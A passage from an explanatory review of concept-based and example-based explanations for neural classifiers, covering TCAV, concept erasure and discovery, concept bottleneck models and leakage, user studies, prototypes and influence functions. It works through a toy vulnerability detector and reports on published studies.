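| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.835 | 0.000 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.574 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 0.350 |
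| Add a smile | 0.642 | 0.242 |

The figures 0.995 and 0.034 are compatible, because arched eyebrows could raise the score slightly for nearly every face and still move few faces over the threshold. But a reader of the TCAV column would conclude that eyebrows matter most to this classifier, whereas noses rank first in the other column.

Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may explain the gap for arched eyebrows. TCAV learns its direction from photographs of people with arched eyebrows, who also tend to have other features in common, such as makeup. The same problem can arise in the toy detector. Suppose the analyst's examples of missing checks all come from functions that receive outside data, (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the only counterexample is (0, 0, 0). The direction then tilts to (1, 1, 2)/√6, all three derivatives are positive, and the TCAV score rises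 from 2/3 to 1. The increase comes from *e*, but the analyst would attribute it to missing checks.

Estimating a concept's causal effect also requires assumptions about what else changes with the concept. In Bjøru and colleagues' causal model, makeup alters the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. Adding makeup switches the label to "attractive" for young women with probability 0.410 if the redrawn photographs include those changes, and 0.353 if only the makeup changes. They learned the model's structure partly from data, using a language model to determine the direction of the influences, and checked the generated images by eye. They concede that the grey-haired faces were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the result for grey hair. These probabilities are therefore better as evidence that a classifier's sensitivity to a concept can differ from the concept's causal effect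 than as measurements of this classifier's behaviour.

### Erasing concepts from the activations

Editing the activations directly avoids the need for an image generator. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, erase a concept from a layer's activations and run the rest of the network on what remains. They find the concept's direction without example pictures, by averaging CLIP's representations of sentences that mention the concept. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and a linear map fitted beforehand translates between its representations and those of the network under study.

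One way to erase a concept is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along its direction. For (1, 1, 1) and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, this gives (0, 0, 1), the repaired function, and the score drops to 0. For (1, 0, 1), it gives (1/2, −1/2, 1), which describes no possible function, and the detector's formula returns 1/4. Erasure can therefore produce activations that no real input would, and the network's response to them may be of little interest. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, erasing one concept can also change the strength of others.

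Their main advance is to test sets of concepts. If "first check missing" and "second check missing" are separate concepts, testing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary at (1, 1, 1), since either one is enough for the label. Canizales and colleagues search for the smallest sets that keep the label when everything else is erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. The same idea, applied to the toy detector's inputs, gave {*a*, *b*} in the discussion of SHAP. To keep the search feasible, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original label. The toy detector satisfies this assumption for every input that it flags, but a network in which some concept is evidence against the label might not satisfy it.

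A single image can have hundreds or thousands of such sets, so Canizales and colleagues grouped images by how a network classified them, such as cats labelled correctly or lakes mistaken for pasture, and looked for sets that recur. In the four groups they studied most closely, ten or fewer sets were generally enough to cover every image, and sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets.

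Some common sets were strange. For satellite images of annual crops they included "fairy" and "coal", and for ships a combination of boat, sausage, wreck and sea. This may mean that the network relies on an odd cue, or only that the map to CLIP is inaccurate. Canizales and colleagues raise the second possibility when they compare networks.

### How much depends on the examples

TCAV and related methods need images labelled with concepts, and few such datasets exist. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two of them, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For 32 concepts that occur in both datasets, they compared the two TCAV directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, and the value for "rock" was slightly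 negative. The linear classifiers had separated most of these concepts well in both datasets, so a good fit doesn't show that the analyst has found the only direction for a concept.

Quite different directions can still give similar TCAV scores, so the cosines alone don't show how often TCAV's conclusion about a concept would change. But explanations from other methods also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's label from the concepts in the picture. The top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A third test labeled single neurons with the concepts that activate them most, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels from the two datasets. For example, one neuron was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with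 Pascal.

The collections differ in what they contain. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" appeared in the Pascal explanation of cornfields. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the classifier's training data, though they admit that this is hard with so few labelled collections. For a vulnerability detector, this would mean taking examples of missing checks from the same kind of software that the detector was trained on.

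### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction in terms of toilets and showers suggests that the network detects those objects and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by measuring how well a linear classifier could detect each concept from a trained network's features. They used normalized average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a given label above pictures without it, adjusted for how common the label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. The gap was wider for a collection of bird photographs, at 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

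They also looked at the five most important concepts in the explanations of ten randomly chosen scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For bathrooms, all five concepts (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder to learn. The network may be recognizing bathrooms in some other way, with the objects only correlated with its output.

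Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That may be too strict. Several unreliable cues can add up to a reliable label, so a network could use faint evidence of a shower without being able to detect showers well. Still, their result means that an analyst who cites a concept the network can barely detect needs further evidence that the network uses it, such as the effect of erasing that concept.

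### Discovering concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. If a network relies on something unexpected, the analyst may never collect examples of it. Discovery methods instead look for recurring patterns in the activations, which people then try to name.

The first widely used method, ACE, comes from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). It cuts pictures of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept, and TCAV then scores its importance. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool that includes ACE. It samples 50 pictures per class by default, cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the segments into ten groups.

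The network takes a full rectangular image as input, so ACE must enlarge each segment and fill in the area around it. Both the segment's outline and the fill can affect the activations. *FACE* (2025) compared methods by deleting or inserting their top concepts and measuring the effect on the network's output. ACE did substantially worse than methods that factorize the activations.

Factorization starts from a table A with one row of activations for each picture or part of a picture, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

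A ≈ UV.

Each row of V is a concept, stored as a direction in the activations, and each row of U records how much of every concept one picture contains. As *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) points out, the known discovery methods all fit this scheme. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) adds that they differ only in the constraints they impose:

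- **Clustering** allows each row of U a single non-zero entry, so each segment belongs to exactly one concept.
- **Non-negative factorization** forbids negative entries in U and V, so concepts can add up but never cancel.
- **Sparse decomposition** allows many concepts in total but only a few in any one picture.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies non-negative factorization to a network's activations on square crops of pictures. The crops need enlarging but have no blank areas to fill, and the factorization suits the many networks whose activations are never negative. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can factorize it again into narrower ones, and it can draw a heatmap for each concept. In the paper's opening example, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A heatmap from an ordinary attribution method shows only where the important pixels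 are. CRAFT's two most influential concepts are "dirt", which is common in the training pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow.

People chose these names after looking at the pictures; the factorization did not produce them. Someone also has to look through ACE's clusters and identify them, as *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) notes. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, automate the naming. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that performs the sparse decomposition, on CLIP's representations of images. A multimodal language model then describes the pictures in which each concept is strongest, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate names and scores them. Concepts score highly only if they are visible, useful for the task and "free of shortcuts" such as background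 scenery. This filter suits Gong and colleagues, who use the concepts to build a new classifier. It is unsuitable for finding out what an existing classifier relies on, because it would discard the shortcuts that such an analysis is meant to find.

When code lacks a length check, there is no segment to cut out, so a discovery method could find the omission only if the network's activations for the surrounding code already reflect it.

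### Whether people recognize the concepts

A discovered concept explains a classifier only to people who can recognize the concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* reports two tests, each with 30 people. In one, participants saw six images and picked the one that did not belong, and the results indicated that ACE's groups were coherent. In the other, participants were asked to tell a concept's segments from a random set and then name the concept. For one group of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Those answers are similar, but when someone faces away, a network that responds to faces would behave differently from one that responds to people.

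In a harder test, reported in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 participants a picture with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. They compared ACE; MCD, which gives each concept several directions; and their own HU-MCD, which adds a modern segmentation model to find meaningful regions.

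| Method | Concepts rated recognizable | Regions assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 67% | 70% |
| ACE | 46% | 43% |
| MCD | 50% | 31% |

People found half of MCD's concepts recognizable but often couldn't tell them apart, because several concepts for one class looked alike. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the level of random choice, which probably makes all three methods look somewhat better than they are. Even so, participants did not recognize about a third of the concepts from the best method. The study covered only everyday classes such as airliners and zebras.

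*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with 72 participants. With the paper's concepts, participants did up to 25% better at spotting the intruder and up to 64% better at choosing the image that completes a set than with those of an earlier method. However, the network learns its concepts during training, so the study provides little evidence about how recognizable the concepts in an ordinary classifier are.

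Part of the difficulty is that people overlook concepts, even ones that humans defined and labelled. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked some of their 125 participants to mark which of these concepts were present in a photograph. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, and 56.8% when they had 32.

An analyst who recognizes a concept also can't assume that the classifier uses it. One of the concepts HU-MCD found for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the training pictures. To find out whether the network relies on the hands, the analyst has to cover them and check whether it still classifies the image as a tailed frog.

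## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

An analyst who finds a concept in an ordinary network still has to test whether the network uses it. A concept bottleneck model makes this test unnecessary by design, because its label depends on the input only through a list of concepts that people have named. The idea is old, but early versions lost ground to more accurate networks that predicted the label directly from the input. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern neural networks.

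### From input to concepts to label

The model has two parts. An encoder g takes the input x and returns a score for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. A predictor f takes only those scores and returns the label, so the whole classifier is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

For the toy detector, let the encoder return c₁ for "outside data" and c₂ for "missing length check". The predictor computes

c₁ + c₂ − 1.5

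and flags the function if the result is above 0. For the input (1, 1, 1) both concepts are present, so the score is 0.5 and the label is "vulnerable". Setting c₂ to 0 moves the score to −0.5 and changes the label. This version gives the same labels as the original formula on all eight inputs. The awkward "at least one" is now the encoder's job, since c₂ has to be 1 if either copy lacks its check.

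The programmer can follow the second step easily but can't tell from c₂ = 1 whether one copy needs repair or both. A separate missing-check concept for each copy would help. The predictor could then compute 2e + a + b − 2.5, which also labels all eight inputs correctly. At (1, 1, 1), setting one of the missing-check concepts to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, while setting both to 0 lowers it to −0.5. A programmer who tries these edits learns that both copies need repair, which the Shapley values didn't show.

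The encoder is still opaque. In a real detector it would be a large network, and the user would see that it reported a missing check but not what in the code caused that report.

### Three ways to train it

Developers need training examples that carry concept labels as well as class labels. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels, while g separately learns to predict the concepts.
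- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimizing the label error plus λ times the concept error.

With a small λ, the encoder can change what the concept units represent if that helps predict the label. At λ = 0, training does nothing to make the units match their named concepts, and the model is an ordinary network.

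Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the knees, the bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better. On the birds, the ordinary network mislabelled 17.5% of the test photographs, the joint bottleneck model 19.9% and the other two bottleneck models about 24%. Training on concepts made the concepts much easier to read out. The bottleneck models got 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong, while linear classifiers of the kind TCAV uses got 9.3% wrong when applied to the ordinary network.

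The bottleneck also made the models less dependent on backgrounds. In one experiment, each species appeared against its own type of background during training and a different type during testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share a concept such as "black wing", so the training images show it against many backgrounds.

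### Correcting a concept

In an intervention, a user corrects a concept score and the predictor then recomputes the label. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can set that concept to its correct value. In the toy example, a programmer who knows that the calling function has already checked both lengths can set c₂ to 0.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones. For the knees, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, because its predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with a small λ got slightly worse when given the true values, because its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

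An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model, and its effect on the prediction may differ from the effect of changing the concept in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling may make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

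Real users also make mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares sources of correction on a synthetic task about robots. One bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time without corrections. When at most one uncertain concept was corrected per robot, accuracy rose to 91.8% with perfect corrections and 88.6% with the benchmark's "expert" corrections, but fell to 83.9% with corrections by a language model. The expert corrections helped less when they covered every uncertain concept, giving an accuracy of 86.0%.

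### Leakage

Suppose the developers of the toy detector label only "missing length check" and forget "outside data". The true concept can't separate (1, 1, 1), which is vulnerable, from (1, 1, 0), which is not. An encoder that trains jointly with the predictor can get round this by using the space between 0 and 1:

| Function | Score for "missing length check" | Label if the cut-off is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
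| Check missing, outside data | 0.9 | vulnerable |
| Check missing, no outside data | 0.6 | not vulnerable |
| Both checks in place | 0.1 | not vulnerable |

Every label is right, and so is every concept prediction if 0.5 separates "present" from "absent". But the concept score now also encodes where the data come from. This is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that the concept itself does not. A programmer would read a score of 0.6 as uncertainty about whether the check is missing. If the programmer then confirms that it is missing by setting the score to 1, the detector flags a harmless function.

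Leakage about the label has an exact definition in terms of mutual information, I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the label. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the true concept reveals 0.20 bits about the toy detector's label and the leaky score reveals 0.95. A concept's score can also leak information about another concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a measure for each kind.

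Leakage can occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained an encoder to recognize two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. They had removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true concepts were always absent and could do no better than chance. The predictor was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and this distance carries some information about which other digit it is.

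A user might conclude from these results that being a 4 or a 5 helps explain why a 7 is odd. In Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, adding a spare, unlabelled score to capture the missing information did not fix the problem, because information about the concepts still mixed across the scores. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the in-between values, but even rounded scores can leak information when there are many of them.

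### A defence of leakage

Most researchers in the field want to eliminate leakage. The position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating it would make the models useless for most real tasks, where nobody can list every concept that matters. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate.

The paper defends what it calls benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions. The extra information must supply what the listed concepts lack, and each concept's own information must sit in a separate component that an intervention can change without disturbing the rest. In the toy example, the encoder could return a second, unnamed number that recorded outside data. The programmer could then correct "missing length check" without wiping that record out. To encourage this, developers add a term to the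 training objective that measures the label error after every concept has its true value:

L = average of loss( f(g(x | C := c)), y ).

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Adding 500 unnamed values and the extra training term raised this to 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts almost as well as the first and still improved when it received corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two restricted models that differed only in their random starting values.

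These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations are as good. Most of the 26-point gain presumably comes from the 500 unnamed values, which the user doesn't see. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a prediction in either kind of model, so users may as well have the more accurate one. But if a model uses only yes/no concepts, those concepts fully determine its output, even when it is wrong. An auditor who has to know what drove a decision could reasonably prefer that model, while someone who mainly wants the right species would not.

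The paper acknowledges that some leaky models become almost impossible to correct when concepts are missing. It also acknowledges that leaked information could be a shortcut, such as a photograph's background, but sets this aside as a general problem with neural networks. This is a weak answer for people who chose a bottleneck to rule out hidden shortcuts.

### Who labels the concepts

A longer list of concepts reduces the need for leakage, but someone has to label each concept. For a vulnerability detector, an expert would have to read each training function and record whether a check was missing. Koh and colleagues note that this work can be worthwhile when examples are scarce. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

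Developers increasingly get the labels from vision-language models, which process images and text together. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Write a description of each concept, or ask a language model which concepts would help to identify each class.
2. Have the vision-language model score how well each training image matches each description, or ask it whether the concept is present.
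3. Train the encoder to reproduce those answers.
4. Train a simple linear predictor on the encoder's outputs.

They compared three such systems with expert labels on three datasets. The automatic labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', even when experts had written the descriptions, and the systems often predicted the right class from poor concepts. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts match their names. Gong and colleagues point out that language models also propose concepts that no image can show, such as the taste of a food. Their own automatically built models averaged 86.97% accuracy across 11 image tasks, against 87.38% for an opaque classifier on the same image features, so lower accuracy is no longer the main drawback of automatic concepts.

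A little expert labelling may recover much of the lost quality. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) spread experts' labels from a few images to similar ones. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those from a vision-language model alone, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the data.

People do not always agree on which concepts make a good explanation. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) showed raters, mostly students, an image with explanations from two automatically built bottleneck models and asked which explanation was more useful. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons. All three agreed in 31.4% of cases, and no two agreed in 12.1%. Their votes also measure whether an explanation seems plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

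### How many concepts people accept

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked their 125 participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and showed them how many of the network's outputs each explanation accounted for. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33% of participants, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%, while only 6% chose 64.

Checking concepts also takes time. Participants spent a median of 17 seconds on an image with 8 concepts and 46 seconds on one with 32. They predicted the network's output correctly 63% to 65% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. The participants were online workers with little knowledge of machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might be willing to check a longer list.

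The bird model's 112 concepts are far more than most people want. Cutting the list to 16 or 32 makes it more likely to be incomplete, which lowers accuracy or encourages leakage. A developer could keep the full list and display only the concepts that most influence each prediction, but the user would see only part of the reason.

### Doctors and card players

Simulated corrections can't show whether people make useful corrections. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 other people played Blackjack with a model's advice.

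The card players did significantly better when they saw the model's concepts, such as the total of their hand, than when they saw only its advice. Players who edited concepts did not do significantly better than those who did not, but they agreed with the model more often, on 87% of moves against 77%. Furby and colleagues interpret this partly as a sign of too much trust. Among the doctors, only 14 of 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Edits usually made the concepts more accurate but often did not improve the label.

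The study had only 13 card players in each of eight groups. The players also had to edit yes/no concepts with sliders, so it was unclear what a halfway setting meant. All the doctors could see and edit the concepts, so the effect of the concepts can't be separated from that of the model's advice.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or phishing, a familiar task with rather vague concepts such as "operational tone". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, an unfamiliar task with visible concepts such as "striped chest". Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the bird labels.

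Each participant judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight and wrong on two. Participants received one of four levels of support: no help, the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts they could switch on and off.

| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
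| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. For the sparrows, both kinds of concept explanation were significantly better than no help, but the label alone was not. The direct comparisons between the concept explanations and the label alone were not significant either, so the results don't show that concepts help more than the label alone. The model alone would have scored 80% in both studies, only slightly below the best groups.

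Appropriate reliance also requires people to override the model when it is wrong. On the emails the model misjudged, people who were shown fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. For the sparrows, the only significant differences were on items the model judged correctly, where people did better with any kind of help than with none.

Participants mostly edited the concepts that needed correcting. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Sparrow judgments were correct 88% of the time when the participant had made an edit and 79% when they had not. For the emails, editing made no significant difference to accuracy.

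About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding them raised the editable group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which was only just significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). This gain may partly reflect self-selection, because people who edited were probably more motivated, while the label-only group still included its least motivated members. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding people who never edited made no comparable difference in the email study. But extra effort may simply help more when the task is to inspect an unfamiliar bird. To separate the effect of editing from that of motivation, researchers would have to randomly assign people to make edits.

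The sparrow study also excluded 196 of its 551 recruits for failing an attention check, and 130 of those had been working without help. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it was. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to see and users engage with them. The effects of the first two conditions are hard to separate here, because the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts.

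Mistaken concepts may also reduce people's trust in the model. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject more of the model's correct labels when more of its concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the groups was small but significant, and no item had more than two wrong concepts.

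## Explaining by similar cases, prototypes and influential training examples

Explaining by concepts requires somebody to name and label them. An exemplar, a case shown as an explanation, needs no names, but researchers choose exemplars in very different ways:

- A nearest neighbour is the known case most similar to the input.
- A typical case represents a class or a large part of the data.
- A learned part is a piece of a training image that the classifier compares with new images.
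- An influential case is one whose removal from the training data would change the output.

The most similar case, the prototype and the most influential training example for an input can all be different, so users can't learn much from a caption such as "similar case" unless they know which method selected the example.

### Nearest neighbours

Suppose the developers of the toy detector have five functions with known labels. The distance between two functions is the number of features in which they differ.

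| Training case (*a*, *b*, *e*) | Label | Distance from (1, 1, 1) | Distance if *e* counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | vulnerable | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | vulnerable | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | safe | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | safe | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | safe | 3 | 4 |

Three cases differ from (1, 1, 1) in one value, and two of them are labelled "vulnerable". A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the majority label among these cases, so they are a faithful explanation of its output. The toy detector uses a formula and no stored cases, so the same neighbours had no part in its result and are only a post hoc explanation of it.

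The nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar known case that the classifier puts in a different class. Here it is (1, 1, 0), which also lacks both checks but receives no outside data. If *e* counts double, (1, 1, 0) moves to distance 2 and ties with (0, 0, 1), the same function with both copies repaired. If *e* counts more than double, the repaired function is the only nearest unlike neighbour. It is also more useful to a programmer, who can add checks but usually can't stop data from coming in. If *e* counts half, (1, 1, 0) becomes the nearest case overall, and a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour would label (1, 1, 1) safe. We can't tell from the five cases which weight is right.

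One solution is to take the weights from the classifier. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, describe "twin systems", which pair a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search. The search multiplies each of the network's activations by its weight for the predicted class, then compares these products instead of the raw inputs. As a small stand-in for the network, fit a linear formula to the five cases by least squares:

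g(a, b, e) = −1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + 3e/4.

If it flags every function that scores above 1/2, it labels all eight possible inputs correctly. Because *e* has three times the weight of *a* or *b*, a twin system for g would count *e* triple and return the repaired function as the nearest unlike neighbour.

An unlike neighbour is a real case, so it can't describe an impossible input, and counterfactual methods can start from it. But in a small collection, it may differ from the input in so many ways that the user can't tell which difference mattered. Ford and Keane cite 2004 research that found that cases near the boundary between classes are often more informative than those closest to the input.

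### Typical cases and the ones they miss

A few representative cases, called prototypes, can give an overview of a large dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone give too simple a picture. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses both prototypes and "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly.

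The method needs a similarity function k(x, z), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. For a set S of m prototypes taken from n cases, it maximizes

J(S) = (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ k(xⱼ, xₗ),

where i runs over all the cases, and j and l run over the prototypes. The first term rewards prototypes that resemble much of the data, and the second penalizes prototypes that resemble one another. Maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy (the MMD of the name), a measure of how much two collections differ. The program adds one prototype at a time. Under certain conditions on k, this shortcut reaches at least 63% of the highest possible J.

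To find criticisms, the program computes for every remaining case x

w(x) = average of k(x, xᵢ) over all cases − average of k(x, xⱼ) over the prototypes.

A value far from 0 means that the prototypes include too many or too few cases like x. The program picks the cases with the largest absolute values, with an extra term that keeps the chosen cases different from one another.

In the toy example, we can define similarity to halve with every change, so it is 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. The single prototype is (0, 0, 1), which has the highest average similarity to the five cases, at 0.525. The criticism is (1, 1, 0), where w = 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25, while the other three cases have −0.05. Neither calculation uses the detector, so any other classifier for these functions would get the same prototype and criticism. They therefore explain the data and not the classifier. An analyst can bring the classifier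 in by grouping the cases by its outputs or by measuring similarity between its activations.

On photographs of dogs, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new animal photograph to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, 55% with randomly chosen examples and 56% with all the images. Criticisms slowed them down, from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes per question. With only four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raised in slides on the paper, the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

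### Learned parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built prototypes into the classifier. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of birds by comparing parts of a photograph with ten learned parts for each species:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own list of activations.
2. For each learned part, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between the part and every cell, and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
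3. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

In the paper's illustration, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Training begins with the weights fixed at 1 between a part and its own species and −0.5 between a part and every other species. Two extra terms in the training objective pull each image towards at least one part of its own species and keep it away from the parts of others. At this stage, each learned part is a list of numbers without a picture. The training program then replaces each part with the activations of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that a user can look at that patch.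 Finally, it adjusts the weights between parts and species while keeping everything else fixed.

ProtoPNet learns its prototypes without labels for parts such as beaks or wings, and Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes. Its explanation consists of the comparisons that produced the score. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last step is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data.

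The first two follow from the design, but the third may not be true. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototypes in medical imaging, points out that each cell's activations can depend on a large area of the image. Two patches may therefore match because of pixels outside the boxes that the user sees. Patches with similar activations may also have nothing medically important in common. Networks have learned prototypes that show text markers on X-rays, image edges and coloured patches stuck to the skin. A user who sees such a prototype can recognize the problem, and in one later design, PIP-Net, can switch the prototype off by setting its weights to 0. It is harder to notice a match that looks sensible but was made for the wrong reason, such as two birds' heads that the network matched by the colour of the background.

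### Training cases that change the output

A developer who finds a wrong output may want to know which training cases are responsible. The direct test is to remove one case, train the classifier again and compare the outputs, but a large dataset would need a new training run for every case. Influence functions, which Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list among the example-based methods, estimate the result without retraining. If the developer removes case z from n training cases, the score of input x changes by approximately

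(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L(z) is the error on z that training tries to reduce, and ∇ means the derivatives with respect to the classifier's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and describes how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. H⁻¹∇L(z)/n estimates how the parameters would change if z were left out of training, and ∇f(x) converts this into a change in the score.

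The linear formula g is small enough that we can retrain it to check the estimate. When trained on all five cases, g gives (1, 1, 1) a score of 1.

| Case removed | Score of (1, 1, 1) after retraining | Influence function's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.875 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.875 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.125 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.125 |

The training case least like the input, (0, 0, 0), affects the output as much as any of the three nearest neighbours. The prototype that MMD-critic selects, (0, 0, 1), has no effect. The fact that a training case is similar to the input, or typical, therefore doesn't show that it caused the output.

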